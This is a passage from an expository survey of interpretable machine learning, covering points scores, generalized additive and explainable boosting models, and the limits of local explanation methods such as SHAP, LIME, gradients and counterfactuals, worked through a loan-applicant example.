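(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

With λ at 0.01, another rule has to correct at least 1% of the training cases to earn its place.

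A points score adds whole numbers instead. Rudin reproduces a five-line score learned by an algorithm called RiskSLIM. The score gives one point for two or more prior arrests and one for being 18 to 24 at release, and subtracts one for being 40 or older. If no other line applies to our 22-year-old, he has two points, which the table converts to a 73.1% risk of arrest within three years. With one point the risk would be 50%, and with none 26.9%. A judge can do this sum on paper and see what the score leaves out.

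Points can also express the loan rule from the previous section, under which an applicant needed sufficient income and either a guarantor or collateral. Sufficient income earns two points, a guarantor and collateral earn one each, and a loan requires at least three. This scoring reproduces the bank's decision for all eight combinations. The applicant with everything has four points, so she would keep the loan if she lost the guarantor, but not if she lost the collateral too. She can work this out from the points and the threshold, but not from the Shapley values of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

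A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces fixed points with a curve for each feature:

score = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*_d(*x*_d).

Here β₀ is a constant, and each *f* is a curve that turns one feature's value into a contribution. The curve for savings can rise until savings reach $15,000 and then go flat, which a straight line cannot do. When the model predicts a yes-or-no outcome, the score is usually in log-odds, and the probability is 1 / (1 + *e*^(−score)), so a score of zero means a probability of 50%.

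Suppose a bank uses such a model, with one two-feature term added, to predict repayment, and lends when the probability is at least 50%. For the 32-year-old applicant with an income of $50,000 and savings of $4,000, it might calculate:

| Term | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Constant | +0.30 |
| Income of $50,000 | −0.20 |
| Savings of $4,000 | −0.70 |
| Age of 32 | +0.10 |
| This income combined with these savings | −0.10 |
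| **Score** | **−0.60** |

The score converts to a probability of 35%, so the bank refuses. The table shows the exact addition the model performed, so none of its entries are estimates. A table of Shapley values could look the same, but here the applicant can also check the curves. If the savings curve and the combined term are both zero at $12,000, her score with those savings would be +0.20, a probability of 55%, and she would get the loan.

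### How an explainable boosting machine learns its curves

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM that learns its curves from small decision trees. According to *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021), the training algorithm first sorts each numerical feature's values into bins with roughly equal numbers of records. The model starts by giving every record the same prediction. The algorithm then calculates the errors and fits a shallow tree to them using only the first feature. It adds a small fraction of that tree's output to the model, recalculates the errors, and moves on to the next feature. After the last feature, it returns to the first.

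Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, used trees with at most three leaves, added 1% of each tree's output, and allowed up to 5,000 rounds. Training stopped early if predictions on separate validation data hadn't improved for 50 rounds. Because each tree uses only one feature, all the trees for a feature such as income add up to a single curve, which can be stored as a lookup table. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, explain that the software also trains several such models on different subsamples and averages their curves.

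With only single-feature curves, raising savings from $4,000 to $12,000 must add the same amount to the score at every income. A two-feature term can make extra savings count for more when income is low. To choose these terms, the algorithm fits a small tree to the remaining errors for each pair of features, keeps the pairs that reduce the errors most, and trains them in the same rotation. People can view each pair as a heatmap. The model usually leaves out effects that depend on three features at once.

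Finally, the software shifts each curve so that it averages zero over the training data, and adds the curve's original average to the constant. Without this step, two versions of the model could make the same predictions but give different explanations. For example, one could have a constant of 5 and the other a constant of 8 with lower curves.

### Exact readings of uncertain curves

Hsiao and colleagues trained an EBM on 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake to predict lateral spreading, in which the ground slides sideways as wet soil loses its strength. The model lowered its risk estimate where groundwater was less than 0.7 metres deep, the opposite of what engineers expect. Only 21 training sites had such shallow water, and just two of them had spread. The researchers saw the fault in the model's curve for groundwater depth and could correct it by redrawing the curve, whereas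 SHAP can reveal a fault like this in a black box but cannot repair it. Together, all their corrections reduced accuracy by 4–5%.

A curve can also look normal and still be unreliable. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) examines how much an EBM would change if it were retrained on newly collected data. The usual way to estimate this is the bootstrap, which retrains the model on many random resamples of the same data. In a simulation with 1,000 records and five features, the bootstrap's 95% intervals for the model's output contained the true value only 29% of the time.

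Fang and colleagues changed the training so that the model averages its trees instead of summing them. This lets them calculate a 95% interval for each curve directly. In one version of their method it is

*f*ₖ(*x*) ± 1.96 × σ × ‖*r*ₖ(*x*)‖,

where σ is the estimated noise in the outcomes and *r*ₖ(*x*) lists how much weight each training outcome has in the curve for feature *k* at the value *x*. In the same simulation their intervals for the model's output contained the truth 95% of the time. They were also nearly seven times as wide as the bootstrap's, and the new model's predictions were somewhat less accurate. The length of *r*ₖ(*x*) shrinks with the cube root of the number of records, so halving the width of an interval takes about eight times as much data.

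Suppose the interval for the applicant's savings contribution runs from −1.40 to 0. The bank's model still used exactly −0.70. But with a contribution of 0, her score would be +0.10 and she would get the loan, so a model retrained on new borrowers might well approve her. She can therefore know exactly why this model refused her, while the interval shows how weak the evidence for that reason is.

### When several sets of curves fit equally well

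The intervals assume that the true relationship is itself a sum of curves and that no two features carry nearly the same information. Suppose every past applicant had lived at their address for exactly as long as they had held their job. The bank's model could add 0.02 for each month in the job and nothing for each month at the address, or the reverse, or 0.01 for each. All three versions give every past applicant the same score. A new applicant who has been in her job for 40 months but moved house a month ago gets 0.80, 0.02 or 0.41, depending on which version the bank happened to train.

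*Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023) calls the general problem concurvity. It occurs when some function of one feature can be written as a sum of functions of the others:

*h*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) ≈ Σ *h*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ), summing over the other features *j*.

The training algorithm can then add any multiple of *h*ᵢ to one curve and subtract the same multiple of each *h*ⱼ from the others, and the total hardly changes. Shifting each curve so that it averages zero doesn't prevent this.

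Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, simulated data in which three features directly affected the outcome. When they replaced one of the three in the model with another feature that was closely related to it, the typical test error rose only from 0.528 to 0.539. An analyst comparing the two models would have little reason to prefer the correct one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that papers should be more restrained in calling additive models interpretable.

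Developers have tried to reduce the problem during training. *InterpretML* (2019), which introduced the EBM software, gives the problem as one reason for cycling through the features. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* adds a penalty for correlated curves. If two features are identical, the penalty makes the model rely on one of them, but Zhang and colleagues note that the choice is arbitrary. They recommend showing experts several models instead of one. Rudin calls this kind of instability an advantage, because an expert can choose the model that makes the most sense without losing accuracy.

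That reply works well for whoever is designing the model. The applicant also still gets an exact account of how the bank scored her, because the bank uses only one version. But the curves can't show whether time in the job or time at the address predicts repayment, so anyone who reads them as findings about borrowers will be misled.

### Readable to whom?

Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, argue that transparency is necessary for understanding but doesn't guarantee it. A decision tree with thousands of branches and a short linear formula whose inputs are meaningless numbers from a neural network are both transparent, but neither helps most readers. Even a small model can mislead. In a study they cite, people looking at a decision tree tended to pick the top feature as the most important, which it may not be. An engineer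 and a loan applicant may need different accounts of the same model, but a model that serves as its own explanation offers little choice of format.

The table of contributions above has this weakness, because few applicants know what −0.70 in log-odds means, although they could follow a points score. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) warns that even experts may not be able to justify an EBM's explanations from their knowledge of the field, and the groundwater curve was a clear example.

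The objection about size is easier to answer, because a reader often needs only part of the model. Rudin describes a bank that refuses a loan if any one of several hundred rules applies. The full list would fill pages, but an applicant with a recent missed payment and a high share of late accounts needs to see only the rule that combines those two facts. Sokol and Vogt agree that such extracts can be truthful, and note that using a separate program to produce them makes readable models harder to distinguish from post-hoc explanation. The extract still differs from a LIME surrogate, because it comes from the model's own rules and not from a second model fitted to its outputs.

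Misreading is harder to deal with. Rudin defines an interpretable model partly by its usefulness to someone, so whether people understand a model has to be tested with those people. Sokol and Vogt's position paper doesn't test this either, but it does show that a published, readable model still has to be explained to people who didn't build it.

### Secret models and models already in use

Some models are black boxes only because their owners keep them secret. Rudin says that COMPAS would apparently be readable if the company published it. A company that charges for each prediction has little reason to publish a short formula, since customers could copy it and stop paying.

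Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, try to give refused applicants true reasons while revealing as little of the model as possible. Their method starts with the rule that caused the refusal and adds conditions that the applicant also meets. If the rule is "income below $5,000", a 19-year-old might be told "income below $5,000 and age 20 or under". The model refuses everyone who fits that description, so Zhong and colleagues count it as faithful. But the extra condition hides that the model also refuses older people with the same income. The method chooses conditions so that the description fits as few people in the data as possible, within a limit on length.

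This protects the company but misleads the applicant. A 19-year-old who reads that explanation will probably conclude, wrongly, that her age counted against her and that her chances will improve when she turns 21. Zhong and colleagues point out that the company could have split its rule into one for people aged 20 or under and one for everyone else, and then the explanation would contain a complete rule. But the applicant would still draw the same false conclusions. They would also tell her that there may be other reasons for the refusal, but that doesn't warn her that part of the stated reason is irrelevant.

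Rudin proposes two forms of regulation. The stronger would forbid organisations to use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists. The weaker would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. She concedes that the stronger rule, applied too broadly, could discourage companies from working on useful problems, and suggests paying developers a lump sum for models they release to the public.

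Neither proposal helps someone who wants to examine a model that a bank or a court is using now. An outsider who can only submit inputs and record outputs cannot read the model's calculation. Rudin accepts studying the outputs but would call the result a "summary of predictions" or a "trend", not an explanation. Her example is the news organisation ProPublica, which fitted a linear formula to COMPAS scores, found that the formula depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. COMPAS may not depend on race beyond race's correlation with age and criminal history, and the fitted formula could not show whether it does.

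## The case that local explanations inform only about simple models

ProPublica's formula for COMPAS was compatible with very different models. In the November 2026 version of their paper on when local explanations are informative, Günther and colleagues develop a general theory of this kind of ambiguity. Researchers had already found that explanation methods contradict one another, that their results change with their settings, and that a dishonest provider can manipulate them. Günther and colleagues argue that a better method would not fix the underlying problem, which is that an explanation of one prediction contains too little information to determine a complicated model, even if the provider is honest and the calculation exact.

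### What counts as informative

Someone who receives an explanation often knows a little about the model already, for instance that it is a random forest. Günther and colleagues represent this knowledge as a class *F*, which contains every function the model might be. The prediction for a case *x*₀ narrows the class to

*F*_predict = { *g* in *F* : *g*(*x*₀) = *f*(*x*₀) },

where *f* is the target model. The explanation *E* narrows it further, to

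*F*_explain = { *g* in *F*_predict : *E*(*g*, *x*₀) = *E*(*f*, *x*₀) }.

Suppose our applicant knows that the bank's score has the form *a* + *b* × income + *c* × savings, but doesn't know *a*, *b* or *c*. From her own score, she can work out only that *a* + 50*b* + 4*c* = 0.40, which infinitely many formulas satisfy. If the bank also gives her the gradient, 0.005 for income and 0.01 for savings, she has *b* and *c* and can calculate that *a* is 0.11. She can then use the formula to work out anybody's score.

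Ruling out a few functions is not enough to make an explanation informative. A decision tree's output is flat between its cuts, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. An applicant who learns that the gradient is zero can exclude trees with a cut at exactly her income of $50,000, but she can't exclude a tree that has the cut one cent lower and treats practically everyone the same way as an excluded tree. The definition is therefore based on predictions for other people. For *n* applicants drawn at random, consider all the combinations of scores that the functions in *F*_predict could give them. The explanation is informative if there is some chance of drawing a group for which the functions in *F*_explain cannot produce all of those combinations. If they can always produce them all, however large the group, the applicant has learned nothing certain about how the model treats anyone else.

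The explanation "Your score is 0.40 because the model gave you 0.40" is perfectly faithful but still fails this test. A gradient also fails if she already knew all the coefficients.

### A ripple too small to notice

Now suppose the applicant knows only that the score stays very close to some straight-line formula. The bank's model might be

score = 0.11 + 0.005 × income + 0.01 × balance − 0.0001 × sin(200 × (balance − 4)),

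with income and balance in thousands of dollars as before. This never differs from the simple bank's score by more than 0.0001, and at her balance of $4,000 the two are equal. But the gradient for savings there is 0.01 − 0.0001 × 200 = −0.01. She would conclude that saving lowers her score, when another $1,000 would raise it by about 0.01. The gradient is correct, but it has the right sign only for about the first five dollars.

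Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative for all such "noisy linear" functions. Let *g* be any other function in the class that gives the applicant the same score as the bank's model *f*. For any finite list of other people, none of whom matches her exactly, we can draw a small ball around her record that contains none of them. We can then build a new function that equals *f* close to her, equals *g* outside the ball, and changes smoothly from one to the other in between. It has *f*'s gradient at her record and *g*'s score for everyone on the list. Since *f* and *g* are continuous and agree on her score, they barely differ inside a small enough ball, so the new function also stays close to a straight line. And since *g* could be any function in the class that fits her score, the gradient rules out no combination of scores for the others that her score alone allows.

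A similar construction works for differentiable functions in general. It works even if there is a fixed limit on how steep they can be, because the slope can still change abruptly. The gradient becomes informative once there is also a limit on how fast the slope itself changes. If the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, every function *h* in the class satisfies

| *h*(*y*) − *h*(*x*₀) − ∇*h*(*x*₀)·(*y* − *x*₀) | ≤ (β/2) × ‖*y* − *x*₀‖².

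With a slope of 0.01 per thousand and β = 0.001, saving another $2,000 raises the score by 0.02, give or take 0.002. With β = 0.02 the margin is 0.04, so she can't tell whether her score would rise or fall. For the rippled formula, β has to be about 4.

### SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals

The other popular methods follow the same pattern.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative if the user also knows of |
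|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions, even with limited steepness; all polynomials | A limit on steepness and curvature, or on a polynomial's degree and coefficients |
| SHAP | Trees of any depth; sums of one-feature trees of any depth | A limit on the depth of a single tree |
| Anchor with exceptions | Trees of any depth | A limit on depth |
| Counterfactual | Trees of any depth; continuous or differentiable functions | A limit on depth, or a limit on steepness plus the counterfactual's own score |

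Apart from the overall average prediction, every value SHAP uses comes from a record that shares at least one feature with the applicant. This is true even though SHAP runs the model on many mixed records and so seems to draw on much more of the model than a gradient does. Günther and colleagues assume continuous features, so nobody else on a random list has exactly her income or her balance. A deep tree can therefore put a tiny leaf around each person on the list, give each of them any score, and adjust some remote region to keep the average the same, all without changing any of her SHAP values. A tree of depth *K* has at most 2^*K* leaves, which limits how many such adjustments it can make.

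The result for sums of one-feature trees is more surprising, because SHAP is exact for these models. For each feature, it returns the height of the curve at the applicant's value, minus the curve's average. But if the curve can be arbitrarily jagged, you can't infer the rest of it from its height at one point. Anyone looking at the published curves of an explainable boosting machine can see the rest, which is a good argument for publishing them.

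If an anchor has 95% precision, the 5% of exceptions could be anywhere the rule applies, including where the people on the list are. An anchor without exceptions is informative even for the deepest trees, because it fixes the decision for a whole region. In any tree, the path of tests that leads to an applicant's leaf is such an anchor, but in a deep tree that path may be very long and apply to almost nobody else.

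A counterfactual shows the decision at a single point. If the bank could guarantee that this point is the nearest counterfactual, the applicant would learn that everybody closer to her than that is also refused, which would be informative for every class in the table. According to Günther and colleagues, the search programs used in practice don't guarantee this. Finding the smallest change to any one feature isn't enough either, because a smaller change to two features at once might also reverse the decision.

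A limit on how steeply the score can change helps if the bank reports a score along with the counterfactual. Suppose the applicant would score 0.56 with $20,000 in savings, and she knows that the score changes by at most 0.01 per thousand dollars saved. Then, if her other details stay the same, she gets the loan with any balance from $14,000 to $26,000. Without the reported score, she couldn't rely on any margin, because $20,000 might be only just enough.

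Günther and colleagues extend their negative results to any finite number of explanations, except that several overlapping anchors may combine into a single anchor that holds for every input it covers.

### Certainty is a demanding standard

"Uninformative" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. Under the definition, we draw the other applicants first and then look for a function that fits them, whereas a real bank fixes its model before the next applicant arrives. If an anchor has 95% precision, then a person drawn at random from those it covers has a 95% chance of getting the same decision, however complicated the model is. SHAP values also give the model's average score, which is the applicant's score minus the sum of the SHAP values. Both facts describe how the model treats other people, but they don't count as information under the definition, which requires certainty.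 Günther and colleagues leave reasoning from high probability to future research. The objection is weaker for gradients, because a gradient comes with no probability that it still holds $100 away.

A counterfactual can also be useful without being informative. If our applicant raises her balance to exactly the suggested figure and changes nothing else, she gets the loan. This does not count as informative under the definition, because a random applicant has no chance of matching that exact point.

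An informative explanation can still be of little use, because any reduction in the possible predictions counts as informative. For example, the proof that SHAP is informative on shallow trees uses only the average score. Günther and colleagues therefore call informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

### When an attribution is no better than guessing

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider questions a user might have, such as whether a slightly higher balance would raise or lower the applicant's score. Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction on the background data. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of one-feature curves, each feature's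 attribution depends only on its own curve.

Imagine two banks whose scores depend only on savings. Near $4,000, the score rises with savings at one bank and falls at the other. Both give our applicant 0.40, and both have an average score of 0.53 because they score people with much larger balances differently from each other. By completeness, the attribution for savings must be −0.13 at both banks, so nobody can use it to tell which bank would raise her score if she saved a little more.

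Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, some model has that behaviour and receives that attribution. The proof requires a class of models that includes functions made of a few straight pieces, as ordinary neural networks do, and some background data outside the range that the user is asking about.

Suppose a user has some rule for turning attributions into the answer "rises" or "falls". Specificity is the rule's worst-case chance of being right about a model whose score rises, and sensitivity is its worst-case chance of being right about one whose score falls. The theorem is that

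specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Flipping a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering "rises" gives 1 + 0, so no rule for reading the attribution beats ignoring it. The same limit applies to deciding whether a feature matters at all, such as whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trial study that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the outcome, which does not follow in general. This result is stronger than the no-free-lunch theorem of Han and colleagues, which guarantees a failure in some neighbourhood, because here the failure is in the range the user asked about.

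The user can often get the answer by running the model directly. To find out what saving up to $10,000 more would do, an analyst can score the applicant's record at eleven balances, from $4,000 to $14,000 in steps of $1,000. If the score changes by at most 0.01 per thousand dollars, the score at any balance in between is within 0.005 of the score at the nearest balance tested. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if there is a limit on how steeply the model's output can change, enough direct queries will always reveal whether a feature matters, while SHAP can still fail to do so under the same limit.

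The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. In one example, a user wants to know whether changing ten pixels by 5% can move a model's output by more than 1%. With about 20,000 queries, the user can detect such an effect over 90% of the time with no false alarms. For an applicant who only wants to know about her savings, a short table of scores takes few queries and answers her question better than an attribution would. *Prospector Heads* (2024) instead presents an attribution method that is neither complete nor linear. The theorem doesn't apply to such a method, but that doesn't by itself make it reliable.

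### Are real models this badly behaved?

These proofs rely on functions built to defeat the explanation. A bank's trained model may be much smoother than the worst function in its class. Training on loan records is unlikely to produce a ripple that repeats every $31.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on real data. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets, including one of credit approvals, and on each of three image collections. For 20 test examples per dataset, they found the true answers by varying one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether the attributions would have led a user to the same answers. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all experiments, so their failure isn't confined to contrived functions. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some tabular tasks but not others. On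 images, every method was close to guessing. The researchers suspect that the tabular networks were simple enough for the slope at one point to describe the surrounding area.

The objection is therefore partly right, since some trained models are smooth enough for a local method to work. But the user of an explanation doesn't know whether the model behind it is one of them, so its smoothness doesn't help her unless somebody gives her evidence of it. Günther and colleagues illustrate this with a shallow tree and a random forest that yield the same counterfactual for the same person, although only the tree reliably gives the favourable decision to records close to that counterfactual.

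Günther and colleagues propose that the evidence should come with the explanation. Along with the gradient, the bank would report a radius *r* and a number δ, and guarantee that within *r* of the applicant the gradient changes by at most δ per unit of distance. They prove that an explanation with this guarantee is informative for functions of limited steepness, while the gradient alone is not. If *r* is $3,000 and δ is 0.001, the applicant can rely on the earlier calculation that another $2,000 raises her score by between 0.018 and 0.022, regardless of how the model treats people with $50,000.

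Such a guarantee may be hard to provide. Testing the model at a few hundred points cannot rule out fluctuations in its output between them, and a recipient would need some way to check the bank's claim. A random forest's output changes in jumps, so the radius couldn't extend past the nearest jump.

Günther and colleagues conjecture that only simple models have useful local explanations for every input. The proposal also makes this seem too strong, because the guarantee needs the model to behave well only near the person concerned. A neural network could meet that condition and still be impossible to read. Günther and colleagues mention networks trained with a built-in limit on steepness, which would be enough for a counterfactual reported with its score, but not for a gradient. If the bank's model is a shallow tree, the bank may as well show the applicant the tree instead of a local explanation.

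Günther and colleagues don't object to local explanations in exploratory work or debugging, where a misleading one may do little harm. If an explanation suggests that a wolf detector responds to snow, the developer can test this on new photographs. A refused applicant usually can't test the explanation she is given, and Günther and colleagues want guarantees for high-stakes uses like this.

### Explanations as statistics

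Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, would ask what something can be used to find out, rather than whether it is an "explanation". Just as an average summarises a long list of incomes in one number, a local explanation summarises a complicated function in a few numbers, given a data distribution and a case. A model's error rate and measures of its fairness also summarise such a function. Bordt and colleagues say such a statistic has an interpretation if it captures some ordinary idea and the connection between the two is clear.

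Counterfactuals meet this standard because they answer the question "what would have to change to get a different prediction?" Anchors meet it too. Attributions are meant to answer "which features are important?", but different methods give very different answers. In the loan example with two ways to qualify, three methods gave income attributions of 2/3, 0.75 and 1. The methods therefore can't all be capturing the same idea. Bordt and colleagues contrast this with the theory of computation, where several independent definitions of "computable" turned out to be equivalent.

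A defender of attributions can reply that each number has a clear meaning once its author states the comparison. The 1 for income, for instance, is what the applicant would lose if her income alone were insufficient. This reply is fair, and it follows Bordt and colleagues' recommendation to state exactly which question a method answers. They expect people to misread attributions even then. Scientists have long mistaken even the p-value, a much simpler statistic, for the probability that a hypothesis is true.

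They apply the same test to readable models. The curves of a generalized additive model show how a prediction would change if savings rose, but not whether the model would discriminate against a disadvantaged group once in use, which requires a fairness measure. They also doubt that any single statistic could capture something as broad as trust, which was LIME's stated aim.

Counterfactuals pass this test but are uninformative about complex models. Both can be true because a statistic can be the answer to a clear question about one record without supporting any conclusion about another.

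Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, value an explanation by how much it improves a decision, such as whether a doctor should order a biopsy. They prove that an ideal reasoner who already has the patient's features and the model's prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from them. Günther and colleagues use a different sense of information. Their loan applicant is trying to find out how an unknown model behaves, whereas the ideal reasoner already knows how every combination of features relates to the disease. A real doctor can still benefit if the explanation makes the available information easier to use, but Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of experiments on AI-assisted decisions in which explanations did not significantly improve people's decisions.

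Scientists often average the size of a feature's SHAP values over many cases and discard the feature if the average is small. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) prove that this can be a mistake even if every one of those values is zero.

For example, suppose a bank's model uses only an applicant's housing and whether they have a mortgage. The bank has four equally common kinds of applicant, which also serve as the background data.

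| Applicant | Score | SHAP value of housing | SHAP value of mortgage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, no mortgage | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Owner, mortgage | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Renter, no mortgage | 0.45 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Lives with family, no mortgage | 0.55 | 0 | +0.05 |

Among these people the score depends only on housing, since owners get 0.50 with or without a mortgage. Yet SHAP gives housing zero in every row and assigns all the differences to the mortgage, because it also runs the model on people who don't exist. The model gives 0.85 to a renter with a mortgage and 0.15 to someone with a mortgage who lives with family, and those two scores exactly cancel the effect of housing.

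The remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the SHAP values. The cases to be explained then include the impossible combinations, and the renter with a mortgage gets a SHAP value of 0.20 for housing. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a feature is safe to discard if its average is still small after shuffling. Their proof also covers KernelSHAP, however well it approximates the true Shapley values.

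## Whether the approximation describes the model near the case

A surrogate can be wrong about how a model behaves even right around the case being explained. The simplest cause is the width of the neighbourhood.

Suppose a model has a single feature and its output is *f*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*. At *x* = 0 the output is falling, with a slope of −1. An analyst draws altered inputs from a normal distribution centred on 0 with standard deviation *s*, and fits a straight line to the outputs by least squares. For normally distributed inputs, the slope of the best line equals the model's own slope averaged over the neighbourhood. The model's slope at any point is 3*x*² − 1, and the average of *x*² is *s*², so

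slope of the surrogate = 3*s*² − 1.

With *s* = 0.3 the slope is −0.73, which is roughly right. With *s* = 1 it is +2, and a reader would wrongly conclude that raising *x* a little raises the output. The sign changes at about *s* = 0.58. For any width *s*, the line passes exactly through the model's output at *x* = 0, so an analyst who compares the two predictions there will find no error.

The wide line is useful for larger changes. The model's output falls until *x* reaches 0.58, then climbs, and passes its starting value at *x* = 1. For a change of 2, the slope of +2 is a better guide than −0.73. A sensible width therefore depends on how large a change the reader has in mind. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how to set LIME's width in a principled way as an open question, and the widths used in practice differ greatly. *Evaluating Local Explainability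 Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) used a width of 0.1. According to *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2026), LIME's default is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, or 3 for a model with 16 features.

### Altered inputs centred on the average applicant

Formulas in Garreau and von Luxburg's paper show how far LIME's distance weights can make up for altered inputs that cluster around the average applicant. Suppose a feature's altered values follow a normal distribution with average μ and standard deviation *s*, the weights have width *w*, and the case has the value *x*. Then the weighted sample is equivalent to an unweighted one centred on

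(*w*² μ + *s*² *x*) / (*w*² + *s*²).

Our applicant's savings of $4,000 are one standard deviation below the average of $12,000. With a width of 3 standard deviations, the centre is only a tenth of a standard deviation below the average, at $11,200. The surrogate then mostly describes how the model treats people with nearly three times her savings.

At the simple bank this does no harm, because each extra $1,000 adds 0.01 to the score at every balance. At the bank that stops counting savings at $15,000, about 31% of the weighted sample lies above the cap, so the surrogate's slope is about 0.007 per $1,000, although another $1,000 would still add 0.01 to her score. A width of 0.3 moves the centre to about $4,700 and gives the right slope. But most altered inputs then have almost no weight, so the fit depends on only a few of them, and this shortage gets worse with more features.

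### Bands instead of values

That calculation applies when the analyst turns off one of LIME's default settings. By default, the software cuts each numerical feature into four bands with equal numbers of training records, even if the target model uses the exact values. To make an altered input, it picks a band at random for each feature and draws a value from within it. The surrogate sees only a 1 or a 0 for each feature, depending on whether the new value is in the same band as the case. The weight of an altered input is

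exp(−*m* / (2*w*²)),

where *m* is the number of features whose band has changed. At the default width, an altered input that differs from the case in every band still has a weight of 0.41, compared with 1 for an input that differs in none. That is barely local.

Very narrow widths fail in another way. With a width of 0.1, changing a single band reduces an input's weight to less than 10⁻²¹, so only inputs in exactly the same bands as the case count, and the surrogate has nothing to compare them with. *s-LIME* (Gaudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that, at this width, every feature had a coefficient of zero in an explanation of a random forest trained on data about wines. Raising the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features.

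In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), Garreau and von Luxburg worked out what the default coefficients mean. If the target model is linear, a feature's coefficient approaches

(model's slope) × (average value in the case's band − average over the other bands).

Suppose savings range evenly from zero to $20,000 and each thousand adds 0.01 to the score. The four bands have averages of $2,500, $7,500, $12,500 and $17,500. An applicant with $11,000 gets a coefficient of 0.01 × (12.5 − 9.17) = +0.033, where 9.17 is the average of the other three bands in thousands. An applicant with $9,000 gets −0.033, though saving another thousand would raise either applicant's score by 0.01. With five bands, both applicants fall in the middle one. Its average is $10,000, the same as the average of the other four, so savings get a coefficient of zero in both explanations.

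Each of these numbers is correct as a comparison between bands. People with between $5,000 and $10,000 do score lower on average than people in the other three bands. But a reader would be wrong to take −0.033 as the effect of saving more. Because of the bands, an applicant with $10,100 and one with $14,900 also get the same explanation, apart from random variation, if their other features fall in the same bands.

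The width can also reduce a feature's coefficient to zero. In their first analysis, Garreau and von Luxburg studied a simplified LIME that uses bands but weights each altered input by its actual distance from the case. They used it to explain the model 10*x*₁ − 10*x*₂, which ignores eight other features. With a width of 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two features matter equally. With a width of 0.53, the second coefficient was zero but the first was not.

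This happens because the coefficient depends on how altered inputs inside the case's band differ from those outside it. Suppose savings are normally distributed, with the average of $12,000 and standard deviation of $8,000 used above. An applicant with $8,000 is in the band from $6,600 to $12,000. A width of about 0.69 moves the centre of the weighted sample to the band's midpoint, $9,300. The average balance inside the band then equals the average outside it, so the explanation of a linear model gives savings a coefficient of zero, however much savings matter to the model.

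In the default software, the width can't remove a linear model's feature from the explanation. But Garreau and von Luxburg found that changing the width reversed the sign of a coefficient for a nonlinear model trained on wine data. They also found that LIME can give weight to a feature where the model is flat. For example, suppose a model raises the score only for high earners with savings of about $11,000. No small change to a low earner's savings affects her score, but if she has the same savings, she can get a positive coefficient for them because she is in the same savings band as the high earners. The effect is weaker when there are many features.

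The same analysis also finds, in LIME's favour, that features the model ignores get a coefficient of zero, apart from random variation, whether the model is linear or nonlinear. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large widths, at which the coefficients stabilize, and consider the default satisfactory. Shrestha and colleagues object that such a large width can't be called local. A wide neighbourhood makes the coefficients steadier and also makes them describe a larger part of the model, so I would not treat this as a disagreement about facts.

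### Running it again

In *Pitfalls of Local Explainability in Complex Black-Box Models*, Maratea and Ferone (2021) accept a little variation between runs of LIME as normal but argue that slightly more undermines trust. They expect explanations to be least reliable near the boundary between two decisions, where people want them most. For example, an applicant who narrowly misses a loan has more reason to ask why than one who was far from qualifying.

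More samples help with this problem. In Garreau and von Luxburg's analysis, the random error shrinks with the square root of the number of altered inputs, so using four times as many halves the error. LIME uses 5,000 by default, while the 2026 study that set the width to 0.1 used 200. But extra samples only make the result repeatable. In the cubic example with *s* = 1, a million altered inputs would give a slope very close to +2 on every run, even though the model's slope at the case is −1.

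### Absent features and people who don't exist

LIME's default sampler draws each feature independently, so even strong correlations between features in the training data are absent from the altered inputs. The surrogate may then depend on how the model scores combinations of feature values that no applicant has.

SHAP faces the same difficulty when it fills in absent features. It has no width to set, because the replacement values can come from anywhere in the background data. In the cubic example, with background data spread symmetrically around zero, the SHAP value at *x* = 0 is zero, since the output there equals the average output. The analyst does have to choose which records supply the replacements. If *S* is the set of features that keep the applicant's values, there are two common definitions of the coalition's value:

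- Marginal: *v*(*S*) is the model's average output when the other features take their values from all background records.
- Conditional: *v*(*S*) is the model's average output among people who share the applicant's values for the features in *S*.

Suppose a model gives a score of 0.8 to applicants with high incomes and 0.4 to those with low incomes, and ignores housing. Half of all applicants have high incomes. Nine in ten high earners own their homes, and nine in ten low earners rent. A low earner who rents scores 0.4, and the average score is 0.6.

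| Version | Low income | Renting |
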